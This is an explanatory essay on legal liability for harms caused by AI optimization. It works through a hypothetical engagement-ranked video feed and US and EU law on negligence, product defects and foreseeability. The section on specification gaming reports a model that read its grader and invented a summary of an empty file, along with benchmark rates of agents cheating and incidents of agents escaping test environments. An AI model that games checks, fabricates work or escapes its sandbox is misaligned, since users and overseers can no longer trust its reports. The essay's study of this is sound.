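# Legal liability for harms that AI optimization causes and no developer intended

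## What counts as an unintended harm from optimization?

Much of today's AI works by optimization, in which engineers pick a number and software adjusts its behaviour to raise it. A video app may maximize the minutes people spend watching. A company may train a chatbot to earn high ratings from the people who read its answers. Sometimes the behaviour that raises the number also hurts someone, although nobody at the company intended the harm and perhaps nobody foresaw it. Liability law determines who pays for the harm. In the United States, most of that law is tort law, the largely judge-made rules on when one party must compensate another for a wrong. European countries have their own rules on fault, and the European Union adds common rules on defective products. Judges and legislators developed nearly all of these rules for products such as cars and medicines, where an engineer had usually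 designed the part that failed.

A system's objective is the formula or training signal that engineers build it to maximize. The objective usually contains a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal the makers cannot measure.

### How a proxy does damage

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items each user sees. Social media feeds are the best-known kind. Companies say they want to show users what interests them, but the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University, notes in its comparison of feed algorithms that this is hard to measure. An app could ask users after every post whether they liked it, though the Institute knew of no platform that did. Companies instead use engagement, which is measured activity such as clicks, watching time, likes and return visits. YouTube's engineers wrote that "recommendation often involves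 solving a surrogate problem". Engagement is also close to what the companies sell, since advertisers pay for attention, and the Institute concludes that feeds are good for advertisers first and users second.

A proxy can fail quickly. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's 2023 essay *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, YouTube ranked videos before 2012 by how likely people were to click on them. Uploaders responded with lurid thumbnails, and clickbait became widespread. YouTube then switched to ranking by predicted watch time, which is also a proxy, though a better one.

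An imaginary video app makes the arithmetic visible, and it will serve as the example for the legal questions as well. For every item it might show, the app computes

score = w1·P(click) + w2·P(comment) + w3·(expected minutes)

and puts the highest score on top. P(click) and P(comment) are the predicted chances, between 0 and 1, that this user will click or comment. Expected minutes is the predicted watching time averaged over all cases, including those where the user ignores the item and watches for zero minutes. The three weights are plain numbers that the company sets. Say w1 = 1, w2 = 5 and w3 = 0.5. The user is fifteen and has lately searched for ways to take up running. The app has three items for her.

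| Item | P(click) | P(comment) | Expected minutes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A physiotherapist's running plan for beginners | 0.30 | 0.01 | 1.2 | 0.95 |
| "What I eat on 500 calories a day" | 0.20 | 0.08 | 2.0 | 1.60 |
| A friend's holiday clip | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.3 | 0.85 |

The diet video scores highest by a wide margin (0.20 + 0.40 + 1.00), although she is less likely to click on it than on either of the other two. People who do click on it stay for ten minutes on average, and many of them comment. The formula has no term for her health, and it gives a comment the same weight whether it thanks the uploader or, as many from alarmed viewers do, begs the uploader to see a doctor.

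The company could only partly fix this by choosing better weights. With w2 cut to 1 and w3 to 0.1, the holiday clip comes first at 0.57, the diet video second at 0.48 and the running plan last at 0.43. No set of positive weights puts the running plan first, because it beats the holiday clip only if w3 is more than about 0.22 times w1, and it beats the diet video only if w3 is less than 0.125 times w1. The running plan, which is the best item for her, can come first only if someone adds a term that measures something other than these three reactions.

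The predictions also reinforce themselves. Most large recommenders, according to the Institute's essay, predict engagement from how similar users reacted to similar posts. If the girl watches the diet video to the end, the app records it and predicts higher engagement with diet videos the next day, for her and for users like her. Suppose that after four months of this she develops an eating disorder. No engineer wrote a rule about diet videos or teenage girls. In a milder, real case from the essay, Netflix users complained that the service seemed to match thumbnails to their race, and Netflix answered that it never asks for race. Both could be right, because an algorithm can reconstruct something like race from viewing history alone.

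Real feeds use the same kind of formula at a much larger scale. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces how the code that X (formerly Twitter) released in 2025 assembles a timeline. A model predicts 15 kinds of engagement for each of some 1,700 candidate posts. The weighted sum of those predictions is the post's base score, which further multipliers then adjust. The release left out the weights that X actually uses, and all 30 in the code default to zero, so outsiders could see which reactions X predicted but not which ones it rewarded. X disclosed more in August 2026. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports Business Insider's reading of the code, in which copying a post's link counted for about 20 points, a reply for 5, a follow for 4, a repost for 1 and a like for 0.5. X can change these weights at any time, but someone at the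 company decided what they would be.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a reverse-chronological feed. The ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the other political side, which users said made them feel worse about that side, and users did not prefer the political posts it picked for them. This is decent evidence of a gap between the proxy, engagement, and the goal of serving users' interests, but it is not evidence of injury, because a court would not award damages for feeling worse about one's political opponents. The obvious remedy, ranking posts by what users said they wanted, reduced the angry material but may have shown people more of what they already believed.

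The same reasoning applies beyond feeds. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a user facing an algorithm that maximizes engagement. The user has a deliberate part that decides whether to start and an impulsive part that takes over afterwards. The platform records the engagement but not which part of the user was in charge. According to the paper, the model also covers language models that optimize for human approval, so a chatbot that flatters people for good ratings raises a form of the same problem as the girl's case.

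### Four things "unintended" can mean

Calling the girl's illness unintended leaves open what people at the company knew, and the law treats the possibilities very differently.

The company might have intended the harm, for example if it also sells diet pills and tuned the feed to make teenagers unhappy with their bodies. Such cases are rare, and strange output is poor evidence of them. The Institute's essay gives the example of web ads showing earwax and toenail fungus. These ads probably run because they get enough clicks, not because someone enjoys disgusting people. Hardly anyone clicks on any ad, so the system counts an ad as successful if one viewer in a thousand clicks out of morbid curiosity.

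Or the company might have known about the harm and tolerated it. Suppose one of its researchers writes a memo reporting that the ranking steers girls who search for exercise towards extreme diets. Managers read the memo, calculate that a fix would reduce watching time by two percent, and leave the weights unchanged. None of them wants anyone to fall ill, so a spokesman could plausibly call the harm unintended. A jury might still treat the decision as worse than carelessness and add punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate.

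In a third version, there is no memo because nobody looked for the harm. The developer could have known about it, since a week of testing with accounts posing as teenagers would have revealed the pattern and doctors had already published on diet videos. Negligence law commonly deals with this kind of harm, and the history of car safety has many examples. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's comparison of feeds, deaths per mile driven rose in the United States in the early 1960s, partly because carmakers preferred chrome to fabric in their interiors. The carmakers were choosing what sold and did not intend to hurt drivers.

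The last kind is harm that nobody could have known about. Suppose the model learned to alternate two harmless types of clip in a rhythm that triggers migraines in a small group of viewers, through a mechanism no specialist had described. Reasonable care would not have prevented this harm, so only some form of liability without fault could make the company pay for it.

The formula, the ranking log and the medical records could be identical in all four versions. The differences are in the emails, experiment results and scientific literature of the time, and most litigation over this kind of harm is about which version fits the case. The plaintiff looks for the memo showing that the company knew, and the company argues that the science was unsettled. The version can also change over time. A harm that nobody could have known about in January becomes one that the company tolerates once the March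 memo has arrived, so a single girl's claim may involve two or three versions.

### Negligence, defects and who may sue

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Newly Possible's *Torts notes*, a set of law-school course notes, list five elements, and a plaintiff needs all of them:

- Duty: tort law requires this kind of defendant to take care in this kind of case.
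- Breach: the defendant's conduct fell below that standard. Releasing the feed to minors without testing it might qualify.
- Factual cause: the breach contributed to the harm.
- Proximate cause, which the notes call scope of liability: the harm is close enough to the breach, in the law's judgment, for the defendant to answer for it.
- Damage: the plaintiff suffered a real loss, such as an illness and the bills for treating it.

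The usual test for factual cause, according to Lewis & Clark Law School's *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence*, is whether the plaintiff would have avoided the harm if the defendant had done what a reasonable person would have done. The feed is therefore compared with a careful version of itself rather than with no feed at all. That can hurt the girl's case, because if a careful company would only have lowered the two weights, the diet video would still have come second and she might well have watched it. Some courts, in some circumstances, accept less and ask whether the breach was a "substantial factor" in the harm. California's standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), uses that phrase.

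According to the outline from Lewis & Clark Law School, proximate cause requires harm of the same general type that a reasonable person would have foreseen. An eating disorder after months of diet videos plausibly meets that requirement. If the girl had broken her wrist falling down the stairs while watching one, her claim would be much harder to make, even though she would not have fallen without the video.

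Product liability focuses on the product rather than the maker's conduct. Much of American law on it follows the Restatements, summaries of legal rules by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. A Restatement isn't binding until a court adopts it, but courts often do. Section 402A of the second Restatement of Torts, from 1965, made sellers liable for injuries from unreasonably dangerous defective products even where the seller "has exercised all possible care". The vast majority of states adopted it, according to CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a casebook chapter. This is strict liability, which doesn't require proof that the defendant was careless. The plaintiff still has to prove a defect, causation and damage. According to Open Casebook, people can get hurt by products that work exactly as they should,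 as when a driver crashed into a bicycle shop in a car that had nothing wrong with it.

The products volume of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* replaced Section 402A with three categories of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its own intended design. A design defect is a flaw in the design itself, shared by every unit made to it. It exists when a reasonable alternative design could have avoided foreseeable harm and its absence leaves the product not reasonably safe. An alternative design is reasonable if it was feasible and would have reduced the risk at acceptable cost. A warning defect exists when reasonable instructions or warnings could have avoided foreseeable harm and their absence leaves the product not reasonably safe.

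Courts take the line between the first two seriously. After a Ford pickup crashed in 1999 and its rear axle came apart, a Texas jury found a manufacturing defect and awarded the driver $215,380. According to CALI, the Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial in 2007 because the trial judge had not told the jurors that a manufacturing defect means a deviation from the maker's specifications. If one server in the imaginary feed had loaded a corrupted file and ranked videos wrongly, its users might have a manufacturing claim. The girl has no obvious manufacturing claim, because the formula put the diet video first and would have done so on every server the company runs. Her case therefore has to be about design or warnings.

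*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how strict product liability has drifted towards negligence for design and warning defects, while manufacturing defects still bring liability without proof of fault. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) sets out the common risk-utility test for designs, under which the plaintiff must point to an alternative that is safer, economically feasible and practical. That burden is controversial even for ordinary goods, and there is a separate dispute over whether a feed counts as a product. A plaintiff can also plead negligent design, for which California has a separate jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1220. Negligence* (2025). Lawyers often bring strict liability and negligence claims over the same facts.

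All of this concerns private suits, such as the one that produced the Meta and YouTube verdict, in which an injured person or their family seeks compensation. An American state's attorney general can also sue, typically under a consumer-protection statute, for civil penalties or a court order that changes the product. Such a case may depend on whether the company misled the public about its feed, in which case the state need not trace a particular girl's illness to a particular ranking. European regulators can often fine a company directly. Bekavac and Mayer note that the European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for three breaches of the EU's Digital Services Act, including the deceptive design of its paid checkmark. The fine did not compensate users, so an injured user would still need to bring her own claim.

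### When the system games its objective

The feed in the example does what its formula prescribes. In specification gaming, by contrast, a system scores well on its stated objective in a way that defeats the objective's purpose. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as gaming if it scores highly on the evaluation but the developers or users did not intend it.

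In one test, a model works through a folder of small tasks, each described in its own text file, and saves its answers. One file, which should contain an article to summarize, is empty. According to the prompt, a program will check only that every task has an answer in roughly the right format. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the empty file, read the checking program, and then made up a correctly formatted summary instead of reporting that the article was missing. This harmed nobody in the test, but an insurer that used such a model to summarize medical files could refuse someone treatment because of an invented page.

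The behaviour is also common in newer systems. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave nine current agents difficult assignments with a planted opportunity to cheat. Cheating scores, averaged over ten kinds of task, ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the instructions could reduce cheating substantially but did not reliably stop it. The scores are weak evidence of how often agents cheat in everyday work, where nobody plants such opportunities, and Phan and colleagues warn that a low score only means the agent passed up the ones they planted. They nonetheless discuss their results alongside the 2026 incidents in which agents broke out of their test environments and attacked outside systems.

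Developers choose how a model is trained, even when they do not intend the behaviour that results. Nobody at Anthropic, for example, wrote an instruction to invent summaries. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, which rewards a model for reaching high-scoring answers, and found that gaming rose by between 32% and 170%. Some legal writing leans towards the view that nobody is responsible for such behaviour. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) argues that emergent actions weaken the link between what a system does and any human decision, and make it doubtful that the manufacturer could have foreseen them. The Knight First Amendment Institute, by contrast, calls it fundamentally inaccurate for companies to describe their feed algorithms as great beasts they have learned to steer but could never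 tame, a description it says lets them take credit when things go well and dodge responsibility when they do not.

Both sides are partly right about the imaginary feed. No employee decided that a fifteen-year-old who wanted to take up running should watch a video about living on 500 calories a day, and probably no employee knew that she had. But somebody did decide that the formula would count a comment as five clicks and give her health no weight. The developer chose the objective but not the behaviour, and tort law has mostly dealt with defendants who chose both or neither.

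## Can a badly chosen objective be a design defect?

The girl in the running example could claim that the formula itself is a design defect. Her lawyer would argue that counting a comment as five clicks and giving her health no weight is a bad design, that every copy of the app shares it, and that the company had a better one available. The court would judge the app rather than the conduct of the people who built it, so in principle she could win without evidence of what they knew. But product liability covers only products, and American judges disagree about whether a feed counts as a product.

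### Is a feed a product?

Two judges reached very different answers in the autumn of 2023. Families across the United States had sued Meta, Snap, Google (which owns YouTube) and TikTok's owner ByteDance, alleging that the companies' apps had addicted their children and made them ill. Judge Carolyn Kuhl ruled on the suits in California's state courts in October, in Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled on the federal suits a month later, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2023). At that stage a judge assumes that the complaint is true and asks whether the law would then offer a remedy, so neither judge decided whether the apps had harmed anyone.

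Both judges turned to section 19 of the products volume of the third Restatement, published in 1998. It defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, can count if people distribute and use them much like tangible goods. Services do not count, even when a business sells them. The drafters did not decide whether software is a product. They noted that academics had long wanted to include it, and that courts might borrow from the law of commercial sales, which treats mass-marketed software as goods and custom-written software as a service.

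Judges have mostly kept ideas out of product liability. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled against mushroom enthusiasts who had become severely ill after trusting a reference book. The court reasoned that the physical book could be a product but the information in it could not. Yet in 1985 a California court had allowed a strict liability claim over a printed chart for pilots that left out the highest ground near an airport. A ranking formula has something in common with both the book and the chart. It produces recommendations, which resemble the advice in the mushroom book, but users don't read the formula itself, which works more like a component than a text.

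Kuhl dismissed all four product liability claims and let ordinary negligence go forward. She compared applying product law here to forcing a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole. She reasoned that a social media platform is intangible, and that it also differs from a mass-produced object because its algorithm responds to each user and the experience changes over time. She also doubted that a jury could weigh the benefits of something with no settled purpose. A lawnmower has an obvious purpose, but a grandmother may want a feed to see her grandchildren's pictures, while a business wants it to find customers.

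This was a small victory for the companies. Courts created strict liability partly to help people injured by flaws that the maker had never noticed. Kuhl pointed out that these plaintiffs instead alleged that the companies set out to maximize children's time on the apps and knew, or should have known, that this would harm the children. She thought negligence, which concerns conduct, suited that accusation better.

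Gonzalez Rogers refused to decide whether whole platforms were products. Instead, she asked whether each feature resembled a tangible object and whether the complaint concerned how it worked or the ideas it carried. She accepted parental controls as products because medicine bottles and televisions have child locks, and tools for limiting screen time because people have long used timers and alarms. She also allowed claims over photo filters, missing labels on filtered photos, obstacles to deleting an account and the procedure for reporting child sexual abuse material. Her order is inconsistent about default time limits, which appear both among the claims she dismissed and among the features she accepted as products.

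On this approach, the girl's claim should depend on whether a ranking formula resembles anything tangible. Gonzalez Rogers never reached that question because she held that Section 230, the 1996 statute that bars treating an online service as the publisher of other people's content, blocked the design claims over algorithms that promote addictive engagement. Her ruling therefore supports treating parts of an app as products, but it does not settle how to treat the objective.

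The precedents Gonzalez Rogers discussed are mixed for the girl. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that a risk-scoring model, which New Jersey courts used when deciding whom to release before trial, was not a product, because information and recommendations are not products under the Restatement. Gonzalez Rogers distinguished that case because nobody distributed the model commercially and because recommendation algorithms were no longer part of the suit before her. The girl could use only the first reason. A Florida court's 2022 decision helps her more. It held that the ride-hailing company Lyft's app was a product, and the alleged flaw was that the app got drivers into the habit of constantly checking it, even while driving.

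Later events have not settled whether a feed is a product. In July 2024 Kuhl's court repeated, in *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024), that the case could proceed on negligence but not on the product claims. The Los Angeles jury that found against Meta and YouTube in March 2026 did so for negligence and never considered product liability, according to *The platform is the product*, an essay on the California law blog SCOCAblog. A judge refused in June to overturn that verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that both companies have appealed. The appeals could well end without addressing the product question.

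Other courts have also disagreed about whether software is a product or a service. SCOCAblog reports that a California judge called that choice a "false dichotomy" and refused to dismiss product claims in a suit over the deaths of minors who bought fentanyl from other Snapchat users. Another California court found Facebook closer to a service, and judges applying California law have disagreed about Uber's app. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida accepted in 2025 that a chatbot app could be a product. The EU has settled the question for its member states by including software in its definition of a product.

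SCOCAblog answers Kuhl by comparing the algorithm to a hammer, which is a product whether its owner builds a house with it or hangs a picture. Each user may see a different feed, but the same algorithm produces every feed. This seems right for the formula in the example, since the weights 1, 5 and 0.5 apply to all users. A thermostat is still a product even though it behaves differently in each house. The essay is less convincing when it denies that platforms have any direct relationship with their users, since the company keeps an account for the girl and records everything she watches.

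Timing is a harder problem than tangibility. Under product law, courts decide whether a product was defective when the maker distributed it. A hammer doesn't change after that, but the company can change the weights in its ranking formula at any time. A court would probably have to examine each version of the formula that ranked the girl's feed during the four months before she fell ill, and the company might have run dozens.

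Much of the evidence would be the same whether the plaintiff sues over a defective product or over careless design. Both claims involve asking whether the company should have chosen a different design, given what the change would cost and how much danger it would remove. Kuhl noted this similarity. But the type of claim affects who has to prove what, and that can decide the outcome in a case with this much uncertainty.

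### What an ordinary user expects

California gives plaintiffs two ways to prove a design defect. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it fails to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Jurors can apply this test from their own experience. One of Kuhl's examples is a kitchen blender, which people expect to chop food without exploding.

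The plaintiffs in her court alleged that neither teenagers nor their parents expect normal use of an app to cause addiction. SCOCAblog agrees and compares the user with a patient who takes a medicine as prescribed and does not expect to become addicted. The comparison is weak, since many patients know from doctors and labels that opioids are addictive.

The girl has a simpler version of the argument. She searched for ways to take up running, and nobody who does that expects months of videos about near-starvation. But the California Supreme Court held in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) that this consumer expectations test is only for cases in which jurors know from everyday experience how safely a product should perform. An illness that develops over four months, with school, family and genetics as rival explanations, fits that description much less well than an exploding blender. The test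 also becomes perverse once a danger is well known, because after a decade of headlines about teenagers and social media, a company could argue that its users expected the harm. The third Restatement accordingly treats consumer expectations as one factor in judging a design, not as a separate test.

### What would a better objective look like?

The other test weighs risk against utility, and section 2(b) of the Restatement bases it on a reasonable alternative design. For an objective, the alternative is a different formula or a limit on what the formula can do, just as a car's alternative design might have a stronger axle. The plaintiffs before Kuhl listed 22 alternatives, including age checks, a feed that ends, blocks at certain times of day and algorithms that do less to encourage addictive use. Public authorities ask for similar changes. Bansal (2026), in *Four States Take Meta to Trial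 in California*, reported that four states would probably ask Gonzalez Rogers to make Meta remove infinite scrolling and delete algorithms built on children's data.

The easiest change to the imaginary app would be to lower the weights on comments and watching time, but as calculated earlier, this moves the diet video only from first place to second. Adding a constraint works better. Suppose the company trains a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, to estimate the probability that a video promotes dangerous dieting. It returns 0.90 for the diet video, 0.01 for the running plan and 0 for the holiday clip. For users under 18, the app subtracts this probability from the video's score.

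| Item | Present formula | Lower weights | Present formula with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running plan | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| "What I eat on 500 calories a day" | 1.60 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Friend's holiday clip | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.85 |

With the penalty, the running plan comes first and the diet video last. But the classifier will make mistakes. It may push down a video that might help the girl, such as one in which a former patient describes her recovery. Because the penalty depends on a video's content, it is also open to objections under Section 230 and the First Amendment that a plain change of weights might avoid.

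A chronological feed removes the objective. It shows posts from accounts the girl follows, newest first, so the diet video reaches her only if she follows the uploader or a friend shares it. The company would reply that people open a video app to discover things they do not already follow, and that a chronological feed is a different product. This is a reasonable argument, since courts do not usually call a convertible defective merely because a fixed roof protects people better in a rollover.

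Time limits reduce exposure without changing the ranking. A default limit of an hour a day would help if the damage comes from long sessions or lost sleep. It would do less for the girl, who might see the diet video in the first ten minutes. Ranking by users' stated preferences would probably have helped her, because she wanted to take up running and would have told the app so. But another fifteen-year-old might tell it that she wants to lose ten kilos by summer. Milli and colleagues found a political version of this problem in their Twitter experiment.

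The plaintiff has to back her alternative with evidence, and the best evidence is often in the company's own files. Companies routinely test feed changes on a fraction of their users. If the imaginary company had tested the penalty, seen watch time fall by two percent and dropped the idea, it could hardly claim later that the design was unworkable.

### The price of a safer formula

Suppose the app has 10 million young users. Under the present objective 0.010% of them suffer a serious injury each year, which is 1,000 people. Under the alternative the figure would be 0.006%, or 600 people. If each case costs $500,000 in treatment, lost earnings and suffering, the change would prevent 400 injuries and save

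400 × $500,000 = $200 million a year.

A jury that applied the test strictly would find the current design defective if the change costs $120 million a year, but not if it costs $300 million. Averaged over all users, the yearly benefit is $20 and the cost is either $12 or $30.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. If the true rate under the alternative is 0.008%, the change prevents only 200 injuries, worth $100 million, and even the cheap version is not worth making. The average cost of a case matters as much. If 11 of the 400 injuries were deaths, and the jury valued each death at $10 million, the saving would rise to about $304 million and the expensive version would be worth making.

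The cost of the change is also hard to determine. Engineers could probably build the penalty for a few million dollars. Most of the $300 million would be advertising revenue that the company loses because people watch less. The Restatement's commentary rules out damage to corporate earnings as a factor in judging a design, which suggests that the lost revenue should not count for its own sake. Any loss to users should count. The change makes users worse off if they would have enjoyed the hours they no longer spend on the app, but if they would have regretted those hours, part of the supposed cost is a benefit to them. The company cannot settle this by pointing to the fall in engagement, because the dispute is about whether engagement measures what is good for users.

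The calculation also assumes that all 10 million users face the same risk. Suppose that 300 of the 400 preventable injuries happen among the 500,000 users who have searched for diets or exercise. Applying the penalty only to them would still prevent $150 million of harm. Because they are a twentieth of all users, the cost might be about $15 million, even on the company's own high estimate. A competent plaintiff's lawyer would propose this narrower design and ask why the company had not considered it.

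The calculation leaves out harm to adults and lesser harms such as lost sleep, which may add up to more than the serious ones. It also leaves out fairness. If the change costs $300 million, the law in effect lets 400 people a year suffer a grave injury so that the others can keep a feed they like slightly better, and a jury may be unwilling to accept that, whatever the result of the calculation.

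### Who has to supply the numbers?

The California Supreme Court shifted part of the burden of proof to the manufacturer in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), where a man was hurt operating a loading machine on a building site. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what its cost and drawbacks would have been. Under the Restatement, by contrast, the plaintiff must prove that a reasonable alternative design existed.

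If the jurors have listened to experts from both sides and cannot tell whether the change would cost $120 million or $300 million, the girl loses in a state that follows the Restatement but wins under *Barker*.

There is a good case for the California rule when the product is a feed, because outsiders can hardly ever produce the numbers. A trial could randomly assign users to the present formula or the alternative and count serious injuries over a year. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between injury rates of 0.010% and 0.006%, at the usual 5% significance level, it would need nearly 800,000 people in each group. The company could run this trial by changing a setting, but no university could do so without the company's help. Even for the company, deliberately leaving nearly 800,000 teenagers on the formula it suspects is more dangerous would raise problems.

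This rule currently does little for California's plaintiffs. *Barker* is a product liability rule, so when Kuhl dismissed the product claims, she also removed the reversed burden of proof from a proceeding that now includes thousands of cases. Those plaintiffs must prove negligence in the ordinary way. This may be the most important practical effect of her ruling, but it gets much less attention than the argument about whether software is tangible.

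### When a model departs from its maker's intentions

Manufacturing defects are easier to prove than design defects, because the plaintiff does not have to show an alternative design and the jury does not weigh risks against benefits. Some learned behaviour looks like a manufacturing defect. Suppose a company publishes a promise that its chatbot will never encourage anyone to starve themselves, and trains it accordingly, but the chatbot gives a girl instructions for living on 500 calories a day. That behaviour plainly departs from what the company intended.

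Courts would probably still hesitate to call this a manufacturing defect, because the copy the girl used was identical to every other copy and was the file the company meant to release. In the Texas case about the Ford pickup, the driver had to show that his truck differed from Ford's specifications. A document about how a chatbot should behave is closer to a statement of aims than to specifications of that kind. If missing an aim were a manufacturing defect, nearly every design defect would be one too, since no carmaker intends its brakes to fail on a wet road. Companies could also avoid liability under this theory by promising nothing specific.

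Specification gaming adds another difficulty. The model that invented a summary of an empty file met every condition in the checking program but defeated the obvious purpose of the task. Its developer had in effect given it two specifications, one in the scoring and one in the instructions, and it followed only the scoring. A judge could reasonably call the mismatch a flaw in the training plan, which would again raise the question of a design defect. The written promise would still be useful as evidence that the company saw the danger and believed a safer model was possible.

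A plaintiff may also be able to establish a defect without showing exactly what went wrong. Section 3 of the Restatement lets a jury infer a defect from the accident itself if accidents of that kind ordinarily result from a product defect and other causes do not fully explain this one. The rule grew out of an older negligence doctrine, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which California's highest court applied in 1944 to a Coca-Cola bottle that exploded in a waitress's hand. "Robot Ipsa Loquitur" (2019), by the legal scholar Bryan Casey, discusses using the doctrine for accidents involving robots. If a delivery robot drives into a parked pram in broad daylight, the parents should not have to find the faulty calculation among millions of learned numbers.

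The inference would not help the girl much. People suffered from eating disorders long before feeds existed, so her illness alone does not suggest a defect. It would be more useful to a shopkeeper who asks an AI agent to tidy a folder and finds that it has deleted the customer database. But while jurors know that bottles should not explode, they may have no idea how often a well-made agent deletes the wrong thing. Records of failures across many users could give them a baseline, but the shopkeeper would then need an expert to explain the records, and the inference would lose much of its advantage.

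### Could the company simply have warned her?

Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the design claim over the algorithms but let the families' failure-to-warn claims proceed. The companies had not made a specific Section 230 argument against the warning claims, and she added that a company could warn people about dangers it knew of without changing anything it published. In the federal cases, families may therefore be able to sue because the companies did not warn them what the ranking formula does to teenagers, even though they cannot sue over the formula itself.

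In the Los Angeles proceeding, the warning claims failed along with the other product claims because the plaintiffs had framed them as product liability. Kuhl left open whether a failure-to-warn claim could rest on ordinary negligence. The plaintiffs then brought one, which *Ruling on Defendants' Demurrer*, a later decision in the same proceeding, calls a "non product negligent failure to warn" claim.

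Warnings are cheap, so the risk-utility calculation is easy. A notice that costs $1 million a year pays for itself if it prevents two of the hypothetical injuries. Choosing the wording is harder. "This feed is ranked to keep you watching" is true, but most people already know it, and makers generally don't have to warn about obvious dangers. "Girls who search for exercise on this app often get videos about extreme dieting" would be more useful to a parent. But a company that knew enough to write that warning would also know enough to fix the ranking. According to the Restatement's commentary, a safer design is preferable to a warning when the maker could reasonably have removed the danger, so the notice might become the plaintiff's strongest evidence that the design was defective.

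The girl would also have to show that a warning would have made a difference. Some states presume that people heed adequate warnings, but a jury may doubt that a fifteen-year-old would have closed the app because of a line of text. A notice to her parents would more plausibly have made a difference. Gonzalez Rogers also classed such notices as a product feature, which she compared to a lock on a medicine bottle.

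### Can a jury judge a trained model?

Companies have long argued that jurors should not redesign complicated machines. In the classic version of this argument, from 1973, the legal scholar James Henderson wrote that every choice in a complex design affects the others, so a court that looks at one injury and one part will miss what a change would do elsewhere. A trained model seems to make this problem much worse. While engineers can show a jury how an axle broke, nobody can point to the place in a recommender system where it learned that diet videos hold the attention of girls who search for running. Retraining the system to forget this may also change what it shows everyone else. Kuhl raised a related concern when she wrote that a feed has no single function against which to measure its benefits.

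But jurors can compare the injuries two versions cause and how useful each one is without looking inside the model. They judge medicines in roughly the same way, without understanding the chemistry. The companies also make their own decisions this way. Their engineers cannot trace every effect of a new weight through the model, so they test the new version on some users and keep it if the numbers improve. A company that routinely runs such tests will find it hard to claim that nobody can evaluate a change to its feed.

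Jurors in California have already heard this kind of evidence. Law360's *Social Media Giants Must Face Expert Testimony On Harm* (2025) reports that Kuhl rejected the companies' attempt to exclude most of the plaintiffs' expert testimony and allowed it so long as the experts focused on platform design. The verdict that followed shows that a jury can reach a decision on design, but not whether this jury weighed the trade-offs well.

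The reply to Henderson is weakest when the companies' experiments were too short or measured too little to detect the harm. A two-week test that records clicks and minutes will not detect an eating disorder that takes four months to develop. If nobody measured health under either version, the jury cannot compare their effects directly and has to rely on experts extrapolating from other studies. That is a reason for companies to measure more than engagement, but it does not help juries in current cases.

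Separate juries may also disagree about the same formula. One might hold the company liable for giving comments too much weight. If the company then cut the weight, a second jury might hear a claim from a lonely boy who stopped seeing his friends' conversations. Carmakers face this risk too, but they do not usually change a car's design every week. In the four states' case against Meta, according to Bansal, the jurors only advise and Gonzalez Rogers makes the final decision. A single judge can therefore consider a whole package of changes and explain the choice in writing, which a jury awarding damages to one family does not do.

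## Is a harm foreseeable if nobody predicted the behaviour?

In negligence, foreseeability depends on what a reasonable person in the company's place would have recognized, and the engineers' actual predictions are only evidence of that. No engineer at the imaginary video app predicted that a girl who searched for running plans would spend four months watching videos about near-starvation. If she sues, the company will argue that it could not have guarded against something nobody saw coming, but the lack of a prediction does not settle whether the harm was foreseeable. Much also depends on how broadly the court describes the harm, because foreseeability concerns the kind of harm.

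### Duty, breach and proximate cause

Foreseeability matters at three points in a negligence case. When deciding whether the company owed any duty, a judge looks at broad categories of conduct. In *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery* (2011), a supermarket's truck driver stopped beside a California freeway to eat, and a man died when his pickup veered off the road and hit the truck. The California Supreme Court held that the supermarket owed a duty of care because stopping beside a fast road can foreseeably lead to a collision. Whether this driver could have foreseen this crash did not matter to the question of duty. A judge in the girl's case would similarly consider whether ranking videos for minors can foreseeably injure them, and would probably say yes.

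The jury usually decides breach by considering how likely and how serious the harm looked before it happened, and what a precaution would have cost. A researcher's memo about extreme diets would matter most on this question. For proximate cause, the jurors start from the injury that occurred and decide whether the risk of that kind of injury is what made the conduct careless. A company can lose on duty and breach and still win the case on proximate cause.

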